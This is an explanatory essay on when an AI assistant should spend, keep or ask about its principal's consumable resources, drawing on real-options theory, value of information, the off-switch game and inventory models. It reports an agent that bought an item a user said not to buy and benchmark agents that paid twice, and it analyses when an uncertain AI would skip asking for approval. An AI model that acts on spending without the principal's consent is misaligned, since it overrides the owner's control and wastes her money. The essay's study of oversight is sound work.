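# When an AI assistant should spend consumable resources that its principal might later want

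## The decision: spend now, keep for later, or ask

Many of the tasks an AI assistant carries out for a person or organisation use up resources. A travel booking costs money, a long programming job runs down a prepaid balance, and a laboratory protocol draws on a stock of reagents. When the assistant controls the resource, it has to decide how much to spend on the current task. It can spend what the task would use, keep some or all of that for something the owner may want later, or ask.

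The *principal* is the person or organisation the assistant acts for and whose resources it uses. A *consumable resource* is anything that can be used only once, such as money, prepaid credits, usage quota or materials. A *reserve* is the part of a resource that someone deliberately leaves unspent for later wants. The *shadow price* is the value of the best later use that the principal gives up when the assistant spends one more unit now. It can be much higher or lower than the purchase price, and having to estimate it is much of what makes the decision difficult.

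A good choice is the one the principal would want, given what the assistant knew or could have found out at the time. Keeping a reserve that nobody ends up needing is not necessarily a mistake, just as buying fire insurance is not necessarily a mistake in a year without a fire.

### An everyday case

Suppose a shop owner has $50 of prepaid credit with a company that sells access to language models. She asks her assistant to sort several thousand customer emails by type of complaint. The company's strongest model would do the job for $45. A cheaper model would do it for $5 but misfile more emails. She has not mentioned any other plans for the credit.

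Suppose the better sorting is worth $60 more to her than the worse one. Suppose also that one other job may come up before the credits lapse, and that it would need $45 of credit and be worth $160 to her. The credits are non-refundable, so what she paid for them no longer matters. If the assistant uses the strong model, $5 of credit will remain, which is $40 less than the other job would need.

With a one in four chance of the later job, the expected loss is $40, which gives a shadow price of $1 for each of the 40 extra dollars spent. The emails return $1.50 per extra dollar, so the assistant should spend. With a one in two chance, the shadow price rises to $2, and the cheap model is the better choice. The two options break even when the chance of the later job is 37.5%.

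The expected loss is smaller if she can top up the balance. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* states that the minimum purchase is $5 and that new credit may take a few minutes to appear. If the later job arrives, she can pay another $40 and get it done. Even if the chance of that is one in two, the expected loss is only $20, or 50 cents per dollar, so the assistant should spend without much hesitation. The assistant can look up the top-up rule itself. If topping up were impossible, it should ask her whether she has another job in mind, because it can't look that up.

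### How the case differs from ordinary budgeting

An assistant spends its principal's money, so being able to make a purchase doesn't mean it has permission to. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using a permission the user granted weeks earlier, and the retailer can't see the newer instruction. The purpose of a purchase also matters, and a spending limit alone would not distinguish a necessary fee from an optional extra. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose between "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never" for a list of everyday actions. These included paying a necessary fee of under $40 to finish something the user had requested, and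 buying an optional travel add-on the user had not requested.

The assistant also doesn't know what the shop owner will want later. She may know that she needs the credits on Thursday but not have thought to mention it, in which case asking works well. Or she may not know yet, because the customer who will create the need hasn't called. Then she can only guess if asked, and the assistant has to reason about keeping her options open much as she would.

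An assistant can ask its principal before spending, an option ordinary budgeting lacks, but each question has an *attention cost*, which is the time, interruption and delay it causes the principal. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tells a shopping agent in its prompts that every question takes the user's time and attention, and that the most burdensome questions are those the agent could have answered itself. The prompts also cap discretionary interruptions and instruct the agent not to treat the cap as a reason to use them all. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by people who use the agent OpenClaw, describes how asking can also fail. Approval requests repeat or go unseen, and some alerts report spending only after it has happened, when the principal has nothing left to decide.

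### Features of the resource that change the answer

**Expiry.** According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, credits that a subscriber buys before 7 December 2026 never expire, while those bought from that date on generally expire after 12 months. By late 2027, an assistant may therefore need to treat two equal balances differently even if they were bought only a day apart. Monthly credits for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, expire sooner. Under GitHub's *Usage based billing for individuals*, the user forfeits any unused credits at midnight UTC on the first of each month. The assistant therefore has reason to conserve credits on the 2nd, when they must last four weeks, but little reason to save them in the final hour before the reset.

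Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, worked out what expiry does to a careful spender. Their model gives a government agency a budget B to divide between two half-years. The agency chooses x₁ and x₂, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ B, to maximise

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)],

where v has diminishing returns and each α, the value of spending in that period, becomes known only when the period begins. If the agency spends in both periods, the best x₁ satisfies α₁v′(x₁) = E[α₂v′(B − x₁)]. The right-hand side is the shadow price of money in the first half. In the second half there is no later use left, so the agency spends everything, however low α₂ turns out to be.

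US federal agencies did 8.7% of their procurement spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 1.9% if spending were spread evenly. Information technology projects begun in that week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. The Department of Justice, which could roll unused technology funds into the next year, had a much smaller year-end surge in technology spending and no drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney caution that this quality result rests on one agency and few contracts.

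An assistant should copy this reasoning only where the resource itself expires, as with leftover quota that becomes nearly worthless when the budget period ends. The agency in the model gains nothing by returning money to the Treasury, but a principal who gives an assistant $200 a month and gets $120 back can still spend that $120.

**Replenishment.** The decision depends partly on how quickly a resource can be refilled and who can refill it. A prepaid balance may refill in minutes, while a weekly quota refills on a fixed day. Most paid Claude plans have both a five-hour and a weekly limit. A subscriber who uses up the week's allowance on Tuesday may wait days for more, unless she has switched on pay-as-you-go credits, which let her continue at the standard metered price. OpenAI lets customers set a monthly cap on automatic recharges, and once an account reaches that cap, only a manual purchase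 adds credit before the next month. An owner at her desk can easily make that purchase, but an assistant working overnight without authority to buy credits has only the remaining balance.

Before spending a resource, an assistant should consider what could replace it and what else it could buy. Until 1 June 2026, Copilot users who ran out of premium requests could keep working with a cheaper, weaker model. GitHub (2026) removed that fallback when it moved to billing by usage, so spending the last credit can now stop later work unless someone pays for more. The range of things a resource can buy also matters. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* prohibit customers from transferring credits or exchanging them for money, and restrict their use to the service for which OpenAI issued them. The principal therefore has far fewer possible later uses for $50 of such credit than for $50 in cash.

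**Sharing.** Uber gives each employee a separate limit of $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2026) quotes. An engineer's assistant that exhausts its allowance therefore takes nothing from a colleague. GitHub instead let businesses pool their employees' credits, so that one person's unused share would not become "stranded capacity". An assistant spending from a pool also has to consider the wants of colleagues it has never dealt with, which are the hardest for it to guess. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) passes on an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget. Separate allowances protect against that accident but leave some people with credits they never use.

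### Overspending and needless hoarding

An assistant *overspends* when it uses units now that would have been worth more to the principal later. It *hoards needlessly* when it holds back units that would have been more useful for the present task. Hoarding can be less obvious than refusing to buy, such as choosing the weaker model, checking half the documents, or stopping after one search when the balance would have covered five.

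Overspending leaves a trace, such as a charge on the card or a job that halts with a billing error. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Uber encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools as much as possible, ranked its engineers on usage leaderboards, and spent its AI budget for the year in the first few months. Everyone could see that the money was gone, but it was harder to tell whether it had been wasted. Uber's chief operating officer said in May that it was very hard to connect the usage figures to more useful features for customers.

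Hoarding usually produces no event for the principal to notice. If the assistant picks the $5 model and $45 of credit later lapses, the shop owner has a sorted inbox and no bill, and she never sees the better sorting she could have had. She may not even see the credits expire. *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a customer's forum post, includes a reply from OpenAI's support team confirming that the company did not send notices before credits expired. Anthropic does email customers in advance, but she would learn from that email only how much credit is left, not what work it should have paid for. Complaints will therefore tend to push an assistant toward hoarding, since the principal can object to a charge far more easily than to an omission she does not know about.

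People also hoard by accident. Rifkin and Berger (2021), in *How Nonconsumption Can Turn Ordinary Items into Perceived Treasures*, report six studies in which passing up a chance to use something made people less willing to use it later. *Psychological specialness spirals can make ordinary items feel like treasures*, in The Conversation, describes one in which 121 participants each received a new notebook. Those who had an early chance to write in it but used scrap paper instead were less likely to use it for a later puzzle than those who had no early chance. This happens partly because people come to feel that the unused thing is special, and there is no reason to assume that a language model shares that feeling. It also happens because occasions arrive one at a time, so people hold out for a better one. An assistant's tasks also arrive one at a time, so a rule such as "keep the balance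 in case something more important comes up" can stop it from spending on any of them.

### What assistants control in 2026

Until recently most assistants could only recommend purchases. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay by card without seeing the card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, so for now the agent asks every time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reported that the company expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Mercury, a financial technology company, already issues businesses cards that an agent can use on its own, each with its own spending limit, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. Agents also draw on cloud accounts, token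 budgets and subscription quotas, often without a purchase screen where someone could refuse.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Formal models give exact answers once someone has set the probabilities and values, which were invented in the email example. An assistant can use these models to see which facts matter and which way each one shifts the decision, but not to find out how likely a particular shop owner is to need her credits on Thursday.

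Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models a wallet and 80 payment tasks, and found that when a seller requested a second payment for data already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. This is good evidence of an avoidable loss, but weaker evidence about how well agents manage a client's resources over months, because the budgets were small, the sellers were simulated, each model had one scored run per task, and no client returned later wanting the unspent balance. The company behind the benchmark also operates the gateway through which it ran the models. The benchmark's measure of waste weights each failure by its cost, so an agent that fails because it bought too little adds less to the total than one that fails after spending a lot.

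Studies of people and organisations can cover real budgets over whole years, but their subjects have motives that an assistant may lack, such as an agency's fear that unspent money will shrink next year's budget. Incident records show what agents have done with real money, but they over-represent overspending because few people report credit that an assistant should have used. They also seldom include the number of uneventful purchases, which is needed to calculate how often agents overspend. Written rules establish what an agent may do, but not necessarily what the principal would want. For example, a $500 limit permits a $480 purchase that the principal may not have wanted.

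## Theory of irreversible spending: the value of waiting and of asking

Spending a consumable resource is irreversible, whereas someone who keeps it can still spend it later. Someone who buys whenever the benefit exceeds the price ignores this difference and will sometimes buy too early. *Real options* theory is the branch of economics that studies such decisions. Its name comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open when one may know more later.

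### One voucher, two possible uses

Suppose an assistant has one voucher for a professional translation, which expires tomorrow night. Its principal, an importer, needs a supplier's contract translated. Using the voucher on the contract is worth $60 to her today, but only $50 tomorrow. The assistant estimates a 30% chance that a customer will send an urgent legal letter tomorrow, and using the voucher on that would be worth $150.

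| What the assistant does today | Letter comes (30%) | No letter (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the voucher on the contract | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Keeps it until tomorrow | $150 | $50 | $80 |
| Asks, if the principal already knows about the letter | $150 | $60 | $87 |

Waiting is worth 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 50 = $80, compared with $60 for spending the voucher now, so the assistant should keep it for a day even though the letter will probably not arrive. If p is the probability that the letter arrives, waiting and spending are worth the same when 150p + 50(1 − p) = 60, which gives p = 0.1. The assistant therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below one in ten.

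Waiting does this well only because there is a fallback. If the assistant kept the voucher only for the letter and otherwise let it lapse, the expected value would be 0.3 × 150 = $45, which is less than using it today. Waiting would then be justified only if the letter had at least a 40% chance of coming. An assistant that leaves the late contract out of its calculation will therefore spend the voucher too soon, and one that still holds the voucher after no letter comes will waste it.

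### Learning and delay

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice of this kind on a larger scale, whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows what it would be worth undisturbed. Development is irreversible, but a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the value of preserving the area now, and this added value is called *quasi-option value*. Henry (1974) made a similar case in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility, and an opportunity to learn before the decision is due.

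Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the effect of learning from the effect of delay, and the same can be done for the voucher. Suppose the assistant had to keep the voucher until tomorrow but choose its use today, before knowing whether the letter will arrive. It would choose the late contract, worth $50, over the letter, which has an expected value of $45. If it can choose after finding out, the expected value rises to $80, so the quasi-option value is $30. Delay alone lowers the contract's value from $60 to $50. Waiting therefore gains $30 from learning and loses $10 from delay, a net gain of $20.

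Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) calls that net figure of $20 the option value, so "option value" can mean either the $20 or the $30 quasi-option value. Fisher examined how the two concepts relate in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and argued in a later article that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate found errors in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003). They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and the value of pure postponement, which is minus $10 for the voucher. To justify waiting, the $30 only has to exceed this $10 cost of delay. An assistant that instead compared the $30 with the $60 it could have today would wrongly conclude that it should spend. Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and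 Cyclical Investment* (1980) is to commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information it brings.

The benefit of waiting depends on how widely the possible values spread. The argument doesn't assume a dislike of risk, because all the figures are plain averages. If the letter were certain to come but worth only $45, its expected value would be the same, but the assistant would have no reason to wait, since both of tomorrow's uses would be worth less than today's $60.

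Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. The customer's letter fits this assumption, but some information can be had only by spending. For example, the assistant could learn how much better the strong model sorts the shop owner's emails by running fifty of them through both models, at a cost of well under a dollar. It would not learn this by waiting with the credit unspent.

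### How much more than its cost a purchase should be worth

Real-options theorists worked mostly on large investments by firms. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes an $800 factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10% interest, the widgets from a factory built now are worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit in today's money is 0.5 × (1,650 − 800)/1.1 = $386. By waiting, the firm gives up a year of sales but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

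Pindyck also shows that if building cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because losing a year of sales would outweigh the protection against a price fall. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build even at $800, because it could not wait for news before deciding.

In the continuous version, the firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost I at any time for a project that is currently worth V. The value V moves at random, and the firm should invest as soon as V reaches a threshold V*:

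V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the risk-free interest rate and σ is the *volatility*, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The *payout rate* δ is the share of the project's value that the firm forgoes each year by not yet owning the project. For an apartment building, it would be the net rent as a share of the building's value.

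The first formula follows from two conditions. Before the firm invests, the option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant. At the threshold V*, this must equal the profit from investing, V* − I. Both must also rise at the same rate with V there, or the firm could do better by investing at a slightly different V. So aV*^β = V* − I and βaV*^(β−1) = 1, and eliminating a gives the threshold.

With 4% interest, a 4% payout rate and 20% volatility, r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04. Then β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and β/(β − 1) is also 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 30% volatility the multiple rises to about 2.8, and at 10% it falls to about 1.4. Doubling the payout rate to 8%, with volatility back at 20%, also lowers the multiple to about 1.4, because the firm forgoes more income while it waits.

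Pindyck took this model from McDonald and Siegel (1986), *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which found that, under realistic assumptions, a firm should hold off investing until a project's benefits are double its cost. In the working paper behind that article, McDonald and Siegel (1982), the multiple is exactly two when the variance σ² equals the interest rate and the firm expects no growth in the project's value. If the firm expects the value to fall by 5% a year, and interest and variance are both 2%, the multiple is only 1.2.

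### Why an assistant should not use the doubling rule

An assistant should not limit itself to buying what is worth twice its price. The contract loses a sixth of its value in one day. Treated as a payout rate, that loss is so much larger than 4% a year that the threshold falls to within 0.1% of cost. An assistant that applied the formula to the contract would therefore use the voucher immediately and lose $20 on average.

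The formula fails here because it concerns one project whose value fluctuates, while the reason to keep the voucher is that a different use may turn up. Pindyck notes that the cost of investing includes the lost chance to use the same resources elsewhere, but his equation has no term for another use. Assistants mostly save resources for such other uses. The need for one also tends to arise suddenly, as with the letter, whereas V changes continuously in the model.

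The firm in the model can also see V at every moment, but an assistant often can't see what its principal wants. If it can't read her inbox, it will know no more tomorrow than today unless she tells it. Waiting has value for an assistant only if new information reaches it in time to change what it does.

Pindyck's main derivation also requires *spanning*, which means that some traded asset, or mix of assets, must move exactly in step with the project's value. An oil company can meet this condition because oil has a market price, but nobody trades an asset that follows one importer's need for translations. Without spanning, we can still compare the options by their expected values, as in the table, but someone has to choose the discount rate because no market supplies the right one. The discount rate hardly matters for a decision about tomorrow but may matter for credits that last a year,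 though a poor guess about the principal's future wants will usually do more damage.

The option in McDonald and Siegel's model also never expires. They note that an opportunity with a known end date is worth less, and that its value generally has no exact formula and must be calculated numerically. A table is enough for one voucher and two days, but a balance that an assistant can divide among many jobs requires the theory of reserves.

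### When waiting is worth nothing

**Expiry.** If the voucher expired tonight, keeping it would be worth nothing. If it were valid for a third day, the assistant would have more reason to keep it. Suppose the letter again had a 30% chance of arriving that day, and the contract were worth $40 by then. If no letter came tomorrow, the assistant could use the voucher for $50 or wait another day for an expected $73. It should wait, and that option would raise the value of keeping the voucher today to about $96. Postponing twice in a row can therefore be correct, and doesn't by itself show that an assistant is hoarding.

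Sometimes the end date is uncertain, for instance because a supplier may withdraw an offer. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of the opportunity disappearing has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the earlier case, where 4% interest gave a multiple of two, a 10% yearly risk lowers the multiple to about 1.5. The assistant should spend the voucher today if the chance that the issuer will cancel it overnight is above 25%, because at 25% waiting is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, the same as spending today.

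**Cheap replenishment.** Suppose the assistant can buy a second voucher tomorrow for $40. It should use the first one today and buy another if the letter comes, which has an expected value of 60 + 0.3 × (150 − 40) = $93. Keeping the first voucher would only make the contract late. The assistant should use the first voucher today if a replacement costs less than about $83.

If the customer won't decide about the letter until next week, the voucher will expire before the assistant learns anything. If the assistant waits until tomorrow, it will face the same decision, but the contract will be worth $10 less. An assistant that says it is keeping its options open should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

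McDonald and Siegel observe that waiting would have no value if a firm could always recover what it spent. A fully refundable hotel room comes close to this case. The assistant can book it now and cancel if plans change, and booking may preserve more options than waiting, since the hotel could fill up.

### What a question is worth

The theory so far assumes that the only way to learn more is to wait. A firm has to wait until next year to learn next year's widget price, but the importer may already know whether her customer is about to write. If she does, the assistant can find out today by asking her. If she says yes, it keeps the voucher for the letter, and if she says no, it uses the voucher on the contract while that is still worth $60. The expected value is 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 60 = $87, which is $7 more than waiting. The assistant should ask if the question takes less than $7 worth of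 her attention and otherwise wait.

The *value of information* is the improvement in the expected result from learning something before acting. Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped to found decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). If a stands for an action, e for a possible answer and U(a) for the value of the action, it is

Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)],

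where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum is over the available actions. In the first term the decision-maker picks the best action after each answer, and in the second it has to pick one action for all cases. For the voucher this is 87 − 80 = 7.

The $7 also equals the 70% chance that no letter is coming multiplied by the $10 that the contract loses in a day. If the contract were worth the same tomorrow, waiting would also give $87, and asking would add nothing. An assistant should therefore ask only when waiting would lose value, and otherwise wait.

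The value of asking also depends on how close the choice is between spending and waiting. With a 1% chance of the letter, asking is worth 90 cents, because the assistant would use the voucher today anyway and would almost always be right. The value peaks at $9 when the chance is 10% and spending and waiting are equally good. It then falls to $1 when the chance is 90%. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing after every possible answer.

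This matters most when the principal knows only part of what the assistant needs. Suppose she knows of half of such letters in advance. If she says that she isn't expecting one, the chance of a letter falls from 30% to about 18%. That is still above 10%, so the assistant should wait whatever she says, and the question would waste her time. Asking could help only if she knew of at least roughly three quarters of such letters in advance. If she knew of nine in ten, the question would be worth about $4.

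An assistant should therefore ask its principal what plans she has already made and how much a delay would hurt. Records of how often surprises have happened before may be better evidence of future ones than her guess.

### The off-switch game and the hotel

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to whether an AI system would let a person stop it. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action worth U to her, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. For a spending assistant, these options correspond to buying, not buying, and asking for approval.

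"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human always allows actions with a positive value and stops those with a negative value, the robot never does worse by proposing first. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the value could be either positive or negative. The gain is the smaller of the expected value of the good actions she would let through and the expected harm from the bad ones she would stop.

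Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives an everyday version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through it. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes entirely from avoiding the bookings she would reject, which make up 40% of cases and are worth −20 on average.

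Rob doesn't need to wait for events, because Alice already knows whether she would like the hotel. The example also assumes that her answer accounts for everything else she might do with the money. In practice, she may approve a $400 room because she likes it and forget about a bill due on Friday. If the assistant knows about the bill and she may have forgotten it, the assistant should mention it in the proposal.

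The game assumes that proposing takes none of Alice's attention. If the attention it took were worth more than 8 to her, Rob should book without asking. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is then worth 40 and proposing 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5, and even a brief question could take up attention worth more than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for people who make mistakes. Their human is more likely to allow an action the better it is for her, but sometimes chooses wrongly, mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², the gain from proposing is

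Δ = s² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions follow the value of the action more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is nearly certain and faces an erratic human should act without asking her. The paper's example is a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

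Making the robot as unsure as possible would not help. In the paper's simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified was more willing to propose but less useful to its human, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The simulations count only the value of the chosen action, so they leave out the human's attention. A shopping assistant that asked about every product on a long list would use up a good deal of it.

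Two later papers narrow the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate a person's preferences from her past choices, and proves that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain. On this account, an assistant that turned a principal's past approvals into a single best estimate and ignored the margin of error would stop asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same set-up to a customer-service assistant, whose human decides whether to allow an action from a noisy sense of its value.

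Even a principal who never makes mistakes may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes go ahead without her if it knows things that she doesn't. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, has read that the cheaper hotel across the road closed yesterday. Alice, his principal, might reject the expensive hotel because she is counting on the cheaper one. Rob could tell her, but the paper also finds that when the two can exchange only limited information, adding communication can make the system defer less in optimal play.

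### Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Neth argues, for two reasons, that the theorem doesn't guarantee that an uncertain assistant will defer.

His first point is that the assistant may not value learning. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected value and are certain to revise their probabilities correctly when evidence arrives. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent following one may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. An agent may also doubt that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should have some such doubt.

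The voucher table suggests a limit to this objection. If the principal knows about the letter and answers truthfully, asking gives $150 when the letter is coming and $60 when it isn't. Neither spending today nor waiting does better in either case, so an assistant has no reason to refuse a free and reliable answer, however much it dislikes bad outcomes. The same is true of the hotel if Alice's decision is reliable. And if the booking can't go through until she presses a button, Rob doesn't have to interpret her answer, so doubts about his own reasoning don't matter. Neth makes a related distinction in a footnote. When the human's choice takes effect automatically, the reason to avoid deferring is that her signals may mislead. An aversion to information matters when the assistant decides after hearing her. The first objection therefore matters mainly when answers are unreliable or the assistant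 is free to reinterpret them.

Neth's second reason is that people send misleading signals. Alice may mishear the proposal, misjudge what she wants or say yes to be polite. Let ε be the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, and suppose that Rob has to follow her answer. Neth calculates that in the case where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. His method gives very different limits in the other two cases.

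| Case | Best result without asking | Result of asking and obeying | Asking is better up to an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |
| Voucher, if the principal knows | 80 | 87 − 34ε | 21% |

Neth is right that deference isn't guaranteed. For any principal's error rate above zero, he can construct a case in which the assistant shouldn't ask, by making the assistant confident enough. But in the case with the 1.2% limit, even a perfect answer was worth only 0.5. When the assistant is in real doubt, asking is still better even if the principal gets about one answer in five wrong, or nearly one in three in the original hotel case.

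The limits also depend on the assistant having to obey. Neth distinguishes deferring from learning, because an assistant that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. If Rob could listen to Alice and then decide, asking would never lower the expected value. But with a 2% error rate in the second hotel case, he would book the hotel with her money even if she said no, which Neth calls cold comfort.

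Neth also worries about high stakes, and his list of irreversible acts includes using up a non-renewable resource. Rare disasters strengthen the case for asking if the assistant takes them into account. The danger is that it hasn't considered them. Suppose that in the second hotel case Rob also allows for a 1% chance that the booking would be worth −1,000 to Alice, perhaps because it would leave her unable to pay her rent. Booking without asking is then worth 29.6 and asking is worth about 40.1 − 50.6ε, so asking is better up to an error rate of about 21%, compared with 1.2% without that possibility.

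This part of Neth's argument most weakens the original claim. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify a person's preferences correctly, since an uncertain system would ask. But once answers can be wrong, whether the system asks depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and Neth sees no reason to think these are any easier to get right than the preferences.

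The two hotel cases show how much Rob can lose by acting on a wrong prior. Suppose the hotel is really worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, Rob believes it is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. Rob calculates that booking without asking gains about 0.3 compared with asking, but it actually loses about 7.5. He should therefore ask if there is more than about a 4% chance that he is overestimating the hotel in this way. If asking takes attention worth 1, the threshold rises to about 17%. An assistant with little record of predicting its principal's wishes should still ask in close cases, even when its own estimate slightly favours going ahead. One that has often guessed right can go ahead without asking in more of these cases.

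## Theory of reserves: inventory control and precautionary saving

The importer's assistant had one single-use voucher. Assistants more often hold a stock that many tasks can draw on, such as a balance of credits, and have to decide how much to keep back. Two branches of economics deal with this decision. Inventory theorists work out how much to stock when demand is uncertain, and most judge a stocking rule by its average result. Economists who study *precautionary saving* ask how much extra a person should save because her future is risky, and their answer depends on how much she would mind a shortfall.

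### How many credits to protect

Suppose an assistant holds ten credits that expire at the end of the month, and each task uses one credit. Plenty of ordinary tasks are waiting now, each worth 40 to the principal. Urgent tasks, each worth 100, will arrive later in the month. They arrive independently and at a steady average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, here with a mean of 3.

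The assistant can consider the credits one at a time. The first credit it protects will be needed if at least one urgent task arrives, the second if at least two arrive, and so on.

| Credits protected | Chance that the last of them is needed | Expected value of the last one | Expected value of all ten credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 400 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 95 | 455 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 80 | 495 |
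| 3 | 0.577 | 58 | 513 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 35 | 508 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 18 | 487 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 300 |

The third credit is worth 58 if kept and 40 if spent now, so the assistant should keep it. The fourth is worth only 35 if kept, so the assistant should keep three credits and may spend the other seven.

This is *Littlewood's rule*. Ken Littlewood worked for the airline BOAC, which had to decide how many seats to hold back from early discount passengers for business travellers who book late. He set out the rule in 1972 in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (reprinted 2005). If an ordinary use is worth p₂, an urgent one is worth p₁ and D is the number of urgent requests still to come, the rule is to protect the xth unit as long as

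p₁ × P(D ≥ x) > p₂.

The left-hand side is the shadow price of the xth unit. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) calls it the displacement cost. The number of ordinary tasks doesn't appear in the rule, so a long queue of them is no reason to cut the reserve.

An older problem in inventory theory has the same answer. A newspaper seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Each paper too few costs her Cᵤ in lost profit, and each paper too many costs her Cₒ. Buying the Sth paper gains Cᵤ if at least S customers come and loses Cₒ otherwise, so it pays as long as Cᵤ × P(D ≥ S) > Cₒ × P(D < S). Rearranged, the *newsvendor rule* is to stock the smallest S for which

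P(D ≤ S) ≥ Cᵤ/(Cᵤ + Cₒ).

The fraction on the right is the *critical ratio*. For the credits, being one short loses 100 − 40 = 60 and having one too many loses 40, so the ratio is 0.6. The chance of at most two urgent tasks is 0.423, which is below the ratio, and the chance of at most three is 0.647, which is above it, so the answer is again three credits.

An assistant that protects three credits and spends the rest will still run out in 35% of months. A larger reserve would give the principal less value on average, and protecting all ten credits is worse than protecting none. Even so, she might conclude that her assistant overspends if she sees an urgent task go undone in about one month out of three.

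### Putting values into the rule

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, extended the theory to organisations that don't sell anything, such as hospitals. Their model includes a *depletion penalty*, the amount the organisation would pay to meet demand that its stock can't cover. They expected managers to have a rough idea of this amount, because managers know what emergency substitutes cost and how much worse the substitutes perform.

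*Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands* (Gallego and Topaloglu, 2019) points out that adding a penalty for each unmet urgent task has the same effect as raising that task's value by the same amount. If an unmet urgent task causes the principal more than about 13 of harm beyond the lost 100, the assistant should protect a fourth credit. It should protect a fifth only if the extra harm exceeds about 117. Any penalty between these two thresholds leads to the same decision, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

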